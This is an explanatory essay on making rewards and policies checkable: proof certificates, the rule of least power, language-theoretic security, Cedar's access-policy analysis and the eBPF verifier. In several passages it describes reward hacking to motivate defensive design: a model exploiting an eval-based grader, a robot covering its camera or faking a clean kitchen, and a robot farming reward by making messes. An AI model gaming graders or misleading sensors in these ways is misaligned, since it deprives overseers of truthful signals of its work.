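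### What a certificate leaves unproved

The Lean proof shows that two formalizations contradict each other, but not that either one matches its source. An expert audited 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one task for the plotting library matplotlib, the connector returned "false" without using the test's requirements. The verdict happened to be right, but the theorem would have held for any test.

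Of 99 wrong verdicts the researchers audited, 69% came from the connector, 20% from the specification and 8% from the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checking. Giving SpecGuard the original tests as well as the altered ones raised the certified share from 51.1% to 67.0%, because it could then identify which requirement had changed. But a team that already had correct tests would have little need for SpecGuard.

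SpecGuard looks for tests that contradict the task description, not tests that are too lenient. Tests that accept a table of stored answers don't contradict the description, because a correct program also passes them. The many tasks with weak tests in the previous section would therefore need a different check.

### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the safety of powerful AI systems should rest on checkable proofs. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

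Proof checkers are attractive as graders because people don't have to trust the AI that finds the proof. GasStationManager argues that formal verification could let people rely on the output of systems smarter than themselves, which would make the proof checker perhaps the most important software in the world. SpecGuard gives some support to having an AI find proofs and a program check them, since none of the audited errors came from the proof checking.

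The main objection concerns the other two parts. Rute said in the same discussion that most things in the world can't be formally verified. For the household robot, somebody would have to define a clean kitchen mathematically and model the robot, the house and the people in it. If the world model leaves out the possibility that the robot covers its own camera, the robot can still cheat even if the proof is valid. Even ordinary software is slow to specify. Yan and colleagues cite a case in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs.

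AI may reduce that effort. On 187 short programming tasks, Biyani and Dvijotham proved that 180 of SpecGuard's specifications were equivalent to ones written by people. But those proofs required trusted specifications for comparison, and nobody has one for what counts as a clean kitchen. The proposal is more convincing for narrow properties that engineers can already state precisely, such as a limit on the force of a robot's arm, although the proof would still depend on an accurate model of the arm.

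## Two arguments for using the weakest sufficient language

Invalid proofs got past Lean with the help of features that can do more than proof checking requires. There are two older arguments, one from web design and one from computer security, for leaving out power that a task doesn't need. Neither is about reward functions, so applying them here is an inference.

### The rule of least power

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, wanted web pages to be useful to many programs. A browser can display a page written in HTML, the web's page format, while other software indexes it or extracts a table of contents. In *Principles of Design* (1998), he gives this as the reason for not making HTML a programming language.

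The example in those notes is a weather report. If a site publishes its measurements as data, a user's software can tabulate, average or plot them, or combine them with other information. If the site offers a Java applet instead, a small program that runs inside the page, the result may look better. But a search engine can't extract the measurements or even tell that the applet is about the weather, so somebody has to run it and look at the screen to find out.

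The architecture group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, approved a fuller version, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn's *The Rule of Least Power*, in 2006. *The Rule of Least Power* advises web publishers to "use the least powerful language suitable for expressing information, constraints or programs", mainly because more software can then analyze and reuse the information. It adds that weaker languages are usually easier to secure, since a bug-free program for matching text patterns lacks many of the dangers of a general C++ environment.

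They also concede that a language can be too weak for its purpose, and that clumsy workarounds then add complexity of their own. They accept that a more powerful language may be the better choice if it is the standard, or if people write it in a simple enough style. Mendelsohn (2012) later objected on a mailing list to paraphrasing the rule as "always implement things in the least powerful way". The rule concerns publishing on the web, and designers who follow it should weigh the drawbacks of a more powerful language but need not avoid JavaScript.

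The W3C finding isn't authoritative on how to write a reward, but its reasons seem to apply to rewards too. A learning algorithm and an auditor can both use a simple reward machine's table. For a Python function that computes the same rewards, running it is the only method that always works.

A weak format protects the recipient only if the program that reads it is limited too. JSON, a text format for data, is a subset of JavaScript, and some early web applications read it by running it as JavaScript. A sender could therefore replace the data with any JavaScript program, and the application would run it. A commenter pointed this out during work on an earlier draft, *The Principle of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006).

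### Input that works like a program

Language-theoretic security starts from this danger. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues describe an attack as a program that the attacker writes in the form of an input. The target's bugs and features together form what they call a "weird machine", which executes that program. A complicated input format gives the attacker more operations to combine.

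Their remedy is to define the valid inputs with a formal grammar, keep that grammar as weak as the task allows, and generate from it a parser that rejects all other inputs. Slides from a keynote at the security conference TROOPERS (2015) add that a program should act on a message only after checking all of its syntax, even if it has to read the whole message first.

Sassaman and colleagues apply this to SQL, the standard language for database queries. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a piece of a query into a web form, and the website pastes it into its own query. Developers often try to filter out dangerous text with regular expressions, text patterns that can't keep track of nesting. A better defense is to identify the few kinds of query the application needs and generate a parser that accepts only those.

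A database can decide whether a query in full SQL is well formed, even though recursive queries made the language Turing-complete. Several popular databases use grammars that are easy to parse, as Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) note in their longer report, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*. Their claim that Turing-completeness makes validation hopeless for full SQL therefore goes too far. The undecidable questions are about what a query will do, such as whether it ever finishes. They recommend rejecting every query outside a safe subset, which lets a checker avoid those questions.

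### Whether two parsers agree

Programs that exchange messages also need to interpret them the same way. Browsers, for example, check a website's identity by reading a certificate. Sassaman and colleagues describe a certificate with four names: www.badguy.com, www.bank.com, www.bank2.com and an asterisk, which stands for any name. The security library OpenSSL read only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site.

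The kind of grammar determines whether an algorithm can rule out disagreements about which inputs are valid. Regular grammars describe flat patterns that a finite-state machine can check. Context-free grammars also allow unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets, and the machine needs a stack to check it.

| Grammar | Is this input valid? | Do two grammars allow the same inputs? | Does one allow only what the other allows? |
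|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Deterministic context-free (the parser never has to guess) | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Unambiguous context-free (each input has one structure) | decidable | open as of 2022 | undecidable |
| Any context-free | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Context-sensitive | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Unrestricted | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

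Many unambiguous grammars are not deterministic, though Sassaman and colleagues treat them as if they were. For example, a grammar can give exactly one structure to each string of a's and b's that reads the same in both directions, such as "abba", but a machine that reads these strings from left to right with a single stack has to guess where the middle is. *Why the equivalence problem for unambiguous grammars has not been solved* (2022) explains that the known proofs that equivalence is undecidable use extremely ambiguous grammars, so they don't settle the question for unambiguous ones. A designer can't always tell whether a grammar is unambiguous, because no algorithm can decide this for every context-free grammar, according to *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019).

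These results concern grammars. A handwritten parser in Python is arbitrary code, so Rice's theorem applies to it even if the format is regular. This is a good reason to generate parsers from grammars instead. It also isn't enough for parsers to agree on which inputs are valid. All three programs in the example accepted the certificate but disagreed about whom it identified.

### Both arguments applied to rewards

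The rule of least power concerns the language in which a designer writes the reward, while language-theoretic security concerns the inputs the agent can send to the code that computes it. A reward can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

Suppose that a designer writes arithmetic tasks as plain data, and a fixed grader compares the model's answer with the expected one:

```python
task = {"question": "17 * 24", "expected": 408}

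def R(answer):
    expected = task["expected"]
    return 1 if eval(answer) == expected else 0
```

The task description is very simple, and a tool can list every expected answer, but the grader runs the model's answer with `eval`. A model can therefore earn the point by copying the question, because the grader then does the multiplication. It can also answer `expected`, the name of the variable that holds the solution. The fix is to accept only an optional minus sign followed by 1 to 20 digits, which a finite-state machine can check, and then convert the text to a number, so that only the number 408 earns the point.

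For the opposite case, suppose an agent picks a delivery route each morning by sending 1, 2 or 3, and a large traffic simulator in Python calculates the reward. The simulator resets every day, so the agent has nothing to program with. However, no tool can determine for every such simulator whether the reward depends on near misses with pedestrians.

A small set of actions can be a powerful input language if the software remembers earlier actions. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of systems that turned out to be programmable, includes the video game Pokémon Yellow. By exploiting a memory bug, a player can write arbitrary programs for the console by walking around and buying items. Because software can remember earlier messages, Sassaman and colleagues count a whole exchange of messages as one input. By that standard, a walking robot that sets 12 joint targets 50 times a second sends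 its simulator one input of 12,000 numbers in a 20-second episode.

Coding models are a harder case because graders have to run the code they submit. A team can still limit the test environment to sending the scoring program one "pass" or "fail" per test. This prevents attacks on the scoring program through those messages, but the reported results may still be false. The household robot's camera input can also be misleading. Every combination of pixels is a valid image, so a parser would accept a photograph of a clean kitchen held in front of the lens.

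### Complexity moves elsewhere

One objection to weak languages is that they move complexity elsewhere instead of removing it. Reward machines put it in the labelling function, and the weight tables for walking robots put it in the Python functions they name. Similarly, engineers often configure software by combining a plain data format with a template language that fills in values, and Google's *Configuration Specifics* warns that the combination is hard for both people and tools to analyze.

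A partial solution is to have a program in a powerful language write a file in a weak one. Google recommends evaluating the configuration first, making the resulting data available for inspection, and only then acting on it. Similarly, a Python script could generate a reward machine with 1,024 states for ten checkpoints, and an auditor could check the machine without reading the script. This works only when the complexity lies in constructing the reward, so it doesn't help if the code has to interpret a camera image at every step.

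A weak language can also be harder for people to read than a short program. Adam Vartanian, a software engineer who favors restricted languages in Increment's *It doesn’t have to be Turing complete to be useful* (2018), concedes this about complicated regular expressions. Suppose a robot that can carry up to 100 parcels should get a reward at the end of the day if it has delivered everything it picked up. In Python, the rule takes one line:

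```python
return 1 if delivered == picked_up else 0
```

A finite-state machine needs 101 states, one for each number of parcels the robot might be carrying. A tool can search them instantly, but few people would want to read them. A restricted language could offer counters with a fixed maximum, so the designer writes the single line and software expands it into the machine. Some weak languages are hard to read even when the text is short, as people's mistakes with temporal logic show.

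### Languages that outgrow their limits

During work on the W3C finding, the software developer Bill de hÓra questioned whether the rule of least power was applicable, because people so often add power to languages that were deliberately weak at first. SQL, for example, became Turing-complete when its 1999 standard introduced recursive queries. Google observes the same tendency in configuration formats. It advises designers to plan for simple programming features from the start, because features added piecemeal tend to interact in unexpected ways. It also recommends adopting an existing configuration language even if it seems too powerful for present needs, which goes against the rule.

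Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn added a warning about overly weak languages in response to de hÓra. They also suggested families of languages, with named subsets for different levels of power. This would help with reward machines, whose simple and general versions now share a name. Separate names wouldn't stop a team from moving to the more powerful version, but everyone would know when it had. Designers can also extend a language deliberately while keeping it checkable, as the developers of eBPF have tried to do.

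Some languages become Turing-complete without anyone intending it. The W3C finding lists CSS, which controls the appearance of web pages, as an example of a language that is easy to analyze. By 2011, Sassaman and colleagues had described HTML5 combined with CSS as Turing-complete. In February 2026, Rebane's *x86CSS* presented a working processor written in CSS alone, which runs compiled C programs without any clicks from the user. It is technically a finite-state machine because it has 1.5 kilobytes of memory by default, but that memory can be in 2^12,288 different states.

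Accidental computational power can cause harm. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* describes how attackers hacked dissidents by combining a memory bug with a virtual computer built from the operations of JBIG2, an image-compression format. The catalogue advises building secure systems without such power from the start, because it is difficult to remove later.

A reward format could become Turing-complete just as easily. Suppose each term in a table can read the previous values of the others, test whether a value is zero, and add or subtract one. The table looks like data, but if its values can be whole numbers of any size, two of its terms could serve as counters, and two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine. If every value has a maximum of 1,000, the table describes a finite machine, and an auditor can search its states.

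## Cedar: an access-policy language designed for automated proof

Cedar is an open-source language for access policies, the rules that determine who may do what to which resource in an application. Its developers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) deliberately limited what it can express, much as the rule of least power advises, so that a tool could prove statements about a set of policies.

Programmers often write such rules into the application itself. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of TinyTodo, an application for shared to-do lists. Before TinyTodo shows a list, four nested `if` statements check whether the user is an administrator or the list's owner, reader or editor. A programmer can easily drop a `not` from such code. To find out whether editors can do everything readers can, an auditor has to read the application's code, much as the auditor of a Python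 reward function does.

With Cedar, the application sends each request to a separate engine, which consults policies such as these:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"GetList", resource)
when { principal in resource.readers || principal in resource.editors };

forbid (principal in Team::"interns", action == Action::"CreateList",
        resource == Application::"TinyTodo");
```

The principal is whoever makes the request. The `permit` policy lets readers and editors see a list, and the `forbid` policy stops interns from creating one. The engine allows a request only if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does, so it denies any request that no policy covers.

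### What the designers left out

The condition in a Cedar policy is a single expression. It can compare values, combine tests with "and", "or" and "not", do simple arithmetic and match text against a pattern. The table lists what it can't do. Cutler and colleagues don't give a reason for every omission, so some of the reasons in the last column are inferred.

| Left out | What Cedar offers instead | What the omission protects |
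|---|---|---|
| Loops and recursion | a built-in test for membership in groups, including groups within groups | evaluation always ends, and a policy can look at only finitely many users and resources |
| User-defined functions | built-in functions, for example for IP addresses and dates | the analyzer has a formula for every operation |
| Side effects and stored state | data that the application sends with the request | the order of the policies doesn't matter, and each question concerns one request |
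| Searching a set with a custom condition | tests for membership, overlap and containment | formulas need no "for all" or "there exists" |
| Sets of mixed types | one type for all elements | every Cedar type corresponds to a type in the solver |
| Null values | a test for whether an attribute exists | a checker can require this test before a policy uses an optional attribute |

Avoiding recursion probably matters most for automated proof. Rego, a popular alternative to Cedar, is based on Datalog, a query language with recursive rules, and no algorithm can decide whether any two Datalog programs are equivalent. Cedar avoids recursion by using data that already list every group to which a user belongs, directly or indirectly. If Aaron is an intern and all interns are staff, Aaron's entry lists both groups, so the policy only has to look them up.

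Types matter for safety as well as for analysis. If a policy misspells `resource.owner` as `resource.pwner`, evaluating it causes an error, and the engine ignores the policy. Ignoring a `forbid` policy could let a forbidden request through. An optional validator catches such mistakes in advance by comparing the policies with a schema, a file that declares the application's types, attributes and actions. Some errors, such as overflow in a sum, can still occur in validated policies, but the analyzer's formulas account for them.

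### From a policy to a formula

AWS released its analysis tools as open source in 2025. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* includes a policy that permits the actions "view" and "comment" when `principal == resource.owner`, so users can view and comment on their own resources.

Write p for the principal, a for the action and r for the resource. Assuming that the schema doesn't group other actions under "view" or "comment", the policy allows exactly the requests that satisfy

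A(p, a, r) = (a = view ∨ a = comment) ∧ p = owner(r).

To find out whether a non-owner can ever view a resource, the tool asks an SMT solver for values that satisfy

A(p, a, r) ∧ a = view ∧ p ≠ owner(r).

No values satisfy the formula, because p would have to both equal owner(r) and differ from it. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that only a resource's owner can view it under this policy. The solver can assign any owner to any resource, so the proof covers every database the application could have.

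Suppose a developer adds `|| resource.public` to the condition. The formula then has solutions, such as p = Bob, owner(r) = Alice and public(r) = true. The tool can turn these values into a concrete request and a small database, and the developer can run the policy on them to see that it allows Bob's request.

To compare two versions of a policy set, the tool searches for a request that one version allows and the other denies. In AWS's example, a policy for a photo-sharing application lets users view their own photos and any image file that isn't private. A developer splits the policy into one `permit` for owners, one `permit` for image files and one `forbid` for private files. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive. The `forbid` overrides both `permit` policies, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. After the developer moves the privacy condition into the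 policy for image files, the tool proves that the two versions are equivalent.

Cedar doesn't allow groups to contain each other, so the condition "team A is in team B, and team B is in team A" can never be true. A solver without this rule would raise a false alarm by returning two such teams as a counterexample. But stating the rule for all possible groups makes the problem undecidable in general, and the solver may time out. Cutler and colleagues instead state the rule only for the users, groups and resources that the policy can access, here A and B. They proved that this is enough. The method works because an expression without loops can access only finitely many of them.

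### Correct answers in both directions

The interval analysis of the energy-efficiency reward was sound but could raise false alarms. Cedar's analysis is also complete, meaning every violation it reports comes from a request and a database that the schema allows. It is therefore practical to block a policy automatically when the analysis finds a fault. With a less precise tool, somebody would have to review each warning first.

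The guarantee assumes that the solver is correct and has enough time to finish. The solver may also check databases that the schema allows but that never occur in practice. For example, it may check one in which an intern owns a list, even though TinyTodo's interns can't create lists.

### Checking the checker

The engine that makes the decisions is an ordinary program of about 16,000 lines, written in Rust. To check it, the developers wrote a much shorter version in a language designed for proofs. They proved properties of the shorter version, for example that a `forbid` policy always overrides a `permit` policy. Then they ran both versions on millions of random inputs and looked for differences.

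The first model was in Dafny. According to Shah's *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, small changes to the program or minor updates to Dafny could make proofs time out. Moving to Lean cut the time to check all proofs from 519 to 185 seconds. It also cut the model's time per test from about 3.3 milliseconds to about 4 microseconds, which allowed far more tests a day. But the proofs about the validator grew from 3,110 to 4,686 lines, because Dafny's solver had filled in many steps automatically.

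Shah counts 25 bugs found by random testing and 4 by failed proofs. In *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues count 21 and 4, so Shah's 25 may be the total for both methods. Torlak's slides, *Cedar* (2024), give later figures of 26 and 6.

Proof and random testing caught different bugs. Testing missed a bug that made the validator run forever on certain rare inputs, which the developers found when they tried to prove that the validator always stops. But testing covered code that had no formal model, such as the parser, where it found six bugs. An unreleased version of Cedar could return the length of a piece of text, but the Rust program and the model counted different units (bytes, code points or visible characters). The developers decided that the feature was more confusing than helpful and removed it from the language.

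Neither method covers the applications that use Cedar. One of Cedar's accepted design proposals describes an application that screened incoming data for names containing `::Action`. Callers could get past the screening by adding a space after the colons, because Cedar still accepted the name. The two programs handled the same input differently, as the browsers did with the certificate. Cedar now rejects such spaces when an application passes it a name as text.

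The translation into formulas needs its own proof. Cutler and colleagues had proved it correct on paper for part of the language. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) provides Lean-checked proofs for the whole language, which also cover the step that turns a solver's answer into a counterexample. The solver may put a category inside itself if the policy never uses that category, so SymCert removes such impossible memberships before it reports the counterexample.

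SymCert took 663 hours of work, 505 of them for proofs. After that, modeling five analyses and proving them correct took one working day. A demonstration tool, run on eight example applications, typically solved a query in under 40 milliseconds and found redundant or overlapping policies in three of the applications. Extending the language still takes a lot of work, however. Adding dates and times took 26 days in Cedar's own formal model and another 8 in SymCert. AWS also runs a Rust version of the analyses in production, which it tests against the Lean version every day but has not proved correct.

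### Adding proofs to an existing language

AWS already had an analyzer, Zelkova, for the older language that controls access to its own cloud services. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, illustrate it with a university course. One policy lets everyone read all the course files, except that students can't read the exam answers. Zelkova can compare this policy with a stricter one and find that the first allows more. The first policy lets anyone outside the university read the answers, because its exception covers only students.

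That language allows two wildcards in text, `*` for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one. They make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, so some questions could take very long to answer. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. Both general-purpose solvers it used failed on a few short patterns, so the team built a third for them. Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or a policy contains something it can't translate. Torlak describes Zelkova's translation as sound but not complete. Cedar also has a `*` wildcard, so even a complete translation doesn't guarantee a fast answer.

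Google added similar proofs to its Common Expression Language (CEL), which engineers use for short conditions, such as rules about what may run on a cluster of computers. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the example of a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production only. Someone shortens it to

`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

The verifier finds that this version also allows port 443 outside production, because "and" binds more tightly than "or".

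CEL lets applications add their own functions, and the verifier has no formula for these until someone translates them. If a possible violation depends on an untranslated function, the verifier reports "Inconclusive" instead of raising a false alarm. It also limits how deeply it examines nested data. Cedar's users get fewer inconclusive answers because they can't add functions.

Several configuration languages guarantee less than Cedar. Dhall has functions but no general recursion, so every program that passes its type checker terminates. Starlark, a dialect of Python for describing how to build software, bans recursion and unbounded loops and gives programs no access to the clock or the network, so the same files always produce the same result. CUE can combine data and constraints in any order with the same result, and it reports any contradiction between them. Dhall and Starlark programs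 can still repeat an operation as many times as their input specifies, so guaranteed termination doesn't make equivalence decidable, as with the counted loops in the first section.

### Where the missing logic goes

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it can't express "at most three refunds a day" by itself. The application has to count the refunds and send the number with each request, and the policy can then require `context.refundsToday < 3`. The analyzer can prove that this policy never allows a fourth refund if the count is right. The counting code is outside the proof, like the labelling function of a reward machine.

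AWS uses Cedar to restrict AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides which tools to call. The service that does this became generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against the policies and blocks any call they don't allow. In one example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an agent may give a bulk discount only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter. The model supplies the quantity, though, so Cedar can check that the number is at least 50 but not that the customer ordered that many.

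Administrators can describe a rule in English and let a language model write the policy. The analyzer then checks for signs of a mistake, such as a policy that requires a customer to be gold and platinum at once, or one that applies to orders of "at least 100 or fewer than 100" items. AWS says this feedback makes the generated policies significantly more accurate but gives no figures. The analyzer would not catch a consistent policy that uses 500 dollars where the administrator meant 50.

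Two additions cover what Cedar leaves out. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes interceptors, which are custom programs that run before or after a tool call. Cedar's analyzer can't check what these programs do. AWS's *Temporal policies* introduces the other addition, Dogwood, a language for rules about a sequence of actions. One such rule lets an agent transfer money to an account only if it has looked up that account's balance within the past hour. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, but Dogwood needs a trustworthy record of past events, according to InfoQ (2026).

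### Which questions carry over to rewards

An access policy allows or denies a single request, while a reward function returns numbers that add up over time. But if a team wrote its reward in a language like Cedar, as one expression without loops or custom functions, several of the questions people ask about Cedar policies would have direct counterparts for the reward.

| Question about access policies | Question about a reward |
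|---|---|
| Do two versions allow the same requests? | Do two versions give the same reward on every step? |
| Does the new version allow anything that the old one denied? | Does the new version ever give more than the old one? |
| Can a non-owner ever view a resource? | Can the reward be positive while the kitchen is dirty? |
| Is one policy redundant? | Does one term never affect the total? |

For example, the tool would compare two versions of a reward function by searching for a step on which R_new ≠ R_old. If both versions contain only comparisons and linear arithmetic, a solver can always determine whether such a step exists. The exponentials in the walking robots' tracking terms would need a substitute, such as a piecewise linear function.

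All these questions concern single steps, but training depends on the return. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behavior is best, but the tool would still report a difference. A reward can also pass the check for the dirty kitchen and still encourage a mess. Suppose the robot gets 1 point whenever the kitchen changes from dirty to clean. The reward is never positive while the kitchen is dirty, but a robot that spills something and cleans it up ten times earns 10 points. Finding this fault requires following the reward over several steps, as the search for positive loops in a reward machine does.

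The `forbid` rule works poorly in a reward function, because an access decision comes before the action and a reward comes after it. Denying a request prevents the action, but withholding a reward only leaves the agent with nothing for it. Suppose a car gets 1 point for arriving, and a rule modeled on `forbid` cancels all reward if it crashes. A crash then scores 0, the same as staying parked. In the formula from the section on driving, the success rate at which driving and parking score equally is p = (0 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0, so driving has a higher average reward than parking even for a car that crashes on 99 trips out of 100. The designer still has to add a penalty and choose its size. Alternatively, an access policy could block dangerous actions, as AWS does with tool calls, but only if a rule can recognize the danger from the request and the data sent with it.

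## eBPF: how a restricted language grew

Cedar still excludes loops and custom functions. eBPF started with similar restrictions, but its developers have relaxed most of them. eBPF lets users run small programs inside the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. Companies use it to route network traffic, trace software and enforce security rules. A mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine, so Linux accepts an eBPF program only if a checker called the verifier can show by static analysis that the program ends and touches only permitted memory.

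### How the verifier works

Developers usually write eBPF programs in C or Rust and compile them to simple instructions, which the verifier reads. According to *eBPF verifier* in the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier starts at the first instruction and simulates every possible path. It records whether each register, a slot for one 64-bit value, holds a number, holds a pointer or has not been set. For a number, it tracks the smallest and largest possible values and any bits whose values it knows. Comparisons narrow the range. If a program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the minimum becomes 9 on the branch where the test is true, and the maximum becomes 8 on the branch where it is false.

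The following fragment counts events by kind. The array `count` has 16 entries of 8 bytes each, 128 bytes in total.

```c
struct table *t = bpf_map_lookup_elem(&tables, &key);
if (!t)
    return 0;
__u8 i = event->kind;
t->count[i] += 1;
```

The lookup in the first line may fail, so the verifier records that `t` is either a valid pointer or null. It follows both branches of the test. In one the program returns, and in the other `t` must be valid. The kind is a single byte, so `i` lies between 0 and 255 and the entry starts between byte 0 and byte 2,040. The entry may be past the end of the array, so the verifier rejects the program.

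The programmer can fix this by adding `if (i >= 16) return 0;` before the last line. On the remaining path `i` is at most 15, so the entry starts no later than byte 120 and ends within the 128 bytes, and the verifier accepts the program. It would also accept `i &= 15`, which sets all but the last four bits to zero, but then an event of kind 16 would be wrongly counted as kind 0. The verifier would not catch this error because it checks only whether the memory access is safe.

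The number of paths can double at every branch, so the verifier skips any state that an earlier, accepted state covers. If it has already accepted the rest of a program for `i` between 0 and 15, it doesn't need to check the same instructions again for `i` between 3 and 7. It rejects the program if it has simulated a million instructions without finishing. This limit is why the verifier itself always stops, as a commenter notes in LWN's *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"*.

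### Correct programs that the verifier refuses

The verifier's ranges cause the same kind of false alarm as interval analysis did for the energy-efficiency reward. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. If the first takes u bytes, the program limits the second to 800 − u, so the second always ends by byte 800. The verifier tracks the second record's starting position and length separately, each as [0, 800]. Their sum has the range [0, 1,600], so the verifier rejects the program even though it is safe.

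*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines 235 rejections reproduced from online questions, bug reports and kernel tests. In 191 cases the program had a bug, most often an unbounded number used as an offset or length, as in the fragment above. In the other 44 (19%) the source code was correct. The developers fixed 18 of these by changing how the compiler translated the code, 14 by changing the environment and 12 by changing the verifier. People seldom post about rejections they understand at once, so the share of correct programs among all rejections may differ.

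Developers often have to restructure correct code. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found 72 changes in popular eBPF projects that were made only to get a safe program past the verifier. In 27 of them, the most common kind, developers split or simplified a program to stay within the verifier's limits. In another 22, they got the compiler to produce instructions that the verifier could follow. The developers of a cache for the database software Memcached needed two programs by design but had to write seven.

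### What users asked for

Linux gained the verifier in September 2014. It banned all loops, which made it easy to show that every program ends but also excluded a wide range of useful programs (Corbet, 2018, *Bounded loops in BPF programs*). Developers got around the ban by having the compiler write out the loop body once per repetition, but every copy counted toward the limit of 4,096 instructions per program.

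The table summarizes later changes, which eBPF Docs, kernel patches and Alden (2024), in *Modernizing BPF for the next 10 years*, document.

| Change | What users needed | What the verifier had to do | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 million instructions (2019) | longer programs | explore more states | none |
| Bounded loops (2019) | loops without copied code | simulate the repetitions | none |
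| `bpf_loop` helper (2022) | millions of repetitions | check the loop body separately | programs still end, but can run much longer |
| Open-coded iterators (2023) | loops over kernel objects, written more naturally | treat the counter as any value in its range | same as for `bpf_loop` |
| Kernel functions, or kfuncs (164 by mid-2024) | new kernel features without a permanent interface | check arguments and track ownership of objects | depends on code outside the verifier's analysis |
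| Arenas and `may_goto` (2024) | general data structures and algorithms | insert run-time checks | some checks move from loading to running |
| Timed `may_goto` (2025) | longer loops | insert a clock reading | the stopping point depends on time |

*bpf: introduce bounded loops* (Starovoitov, 2019) made the verifier simulate each repetition of a bounded loop. This kept the original guarantee, but a loop that repeats 1,000 instructions 1,000 times can use up the whole limit. The `bpf_loop` helper allows about 8.4 million repetitions and is designed so that they always end, so the verifier doesn't have to check each one. A loop with a body of 1,000 instructions could then execute 8.4 billion instructions. It would still terminate, but only after a few seconds on a modern processor, which is a long time inside a kernel.

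Kernel functions (kfuncs) let eBPF programs get around the language's restrictions, because the verifier checks that a program passes the right kind of argument but doesn't analyze the function's body. Linux already had a set of helper functions, but they were permanent, which made it hard to experiment. Any kernel module can add a kfunc, and its developers can change it later. By June 2024 the kernel had 211 helpers and 164 kfuncs.

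An arena is a large block of memory that a program can use much as an ordinary C program uses its memory. *bpf: Introduce may_goto instruction* notes that arena pointers need no bounds check on access, so the verifier doesn't have to track their ranges. The `may_goto` instruction ends a loop when a hidden counter runs out. The Linux kernel's *bpf: Add verifier support for timed may_goto* replaced the counter with a clock to allow longer loops. This is enough for a kernel, where the loop only has to stop, but a reward function with a timed loop could return different rewards for the same state on fast and slow computers.

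Developers are still adding features. Zingerman (2026) reports in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* that even loops of modest length can reach the million-instruction limit when nested, and that the existing workarounds force programmers to rewrite natural C loops. Zingerman is working on a way to verify bounded loops without simulating every repetition. According to Bootlin's *eBPF at LSFMMBPF 2026* (2026), kernel developers discussed new features such as coroutines, which can pause and resume, and function arguments passed in memory.

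SQL grew in a similar way. A basic query can't find everyone who works under a manager, directly or indirectly, because the number of levels isn't known in advance. Recursive queries, the addition that made SQL Turing-complete, can. Databases limit these queries at run time. MySQL, for example, stops them after 1,000 rounds by default. PostgreSQL also lets administrators add functions written in Python, which an SQL analyzer can't check. In both eBPF and SQL, developers added special features to meet reasonable needs, and part of the checking then had to happen at run time or could no longer be done by the language's analyzer.

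### Whether eBPF is Turing-complete

According to Alden's report, Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF, said in 2024 that it was already Turing-complete. Arenas provided almost everything needed to write an interpreter for another language in eBPF, which lacked only a way to jump to a computed address.

Isovalent, a company that develops eBPF software, demonstrated the same claim with the Game of Life, in which simple rules decide which cells of a grid live or die each round. On an unlimited grid, the game can perform any computation. Isovalent's program calculates one round and sets a timer that starts the next round two seconds later, so the game can go on forever.

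The verifier can still guarantee that each run of an eBPF program ends, so a single run is not Turing-complete. A program that keeps restarting itself is Turing-complete in the same loose sense as Python on a real computer. It lacks only unlimited memory, since the kernel stores the grid in finite memory. Whether a particular cell will ever come alive depends on all the runs together, and with unlimited memory this question would be undecidable.

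### Errors in the checker

Every addition makes the verifier more complicated. In *bpf: bounded loops and other features* (2019), a kernel developer warned that the verifier's complexity had reached the point "where it's very easy to miss issues". According to Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025), the rule for skipping covered states, which Linux added three days after the verifier's first version, needed major additions or rewrites in 2017, in 2019 and twice in 2025. More than nine years after the first release, *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) noted that nobody had written a complete description of eBPF's design and implementation.

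The most serious errors are soundness bugs, in which the verifier calculates too narrow a range and accepts an unsafe program. An attacker can then use that program to read or overwrite kernel memory.

Researchers have used a framework called Agni to prove that the verifier's rules for arithmetic and jumps are sound in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1. But *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) points out that these proofs assume the verifier's set of possible values contains at least one value.

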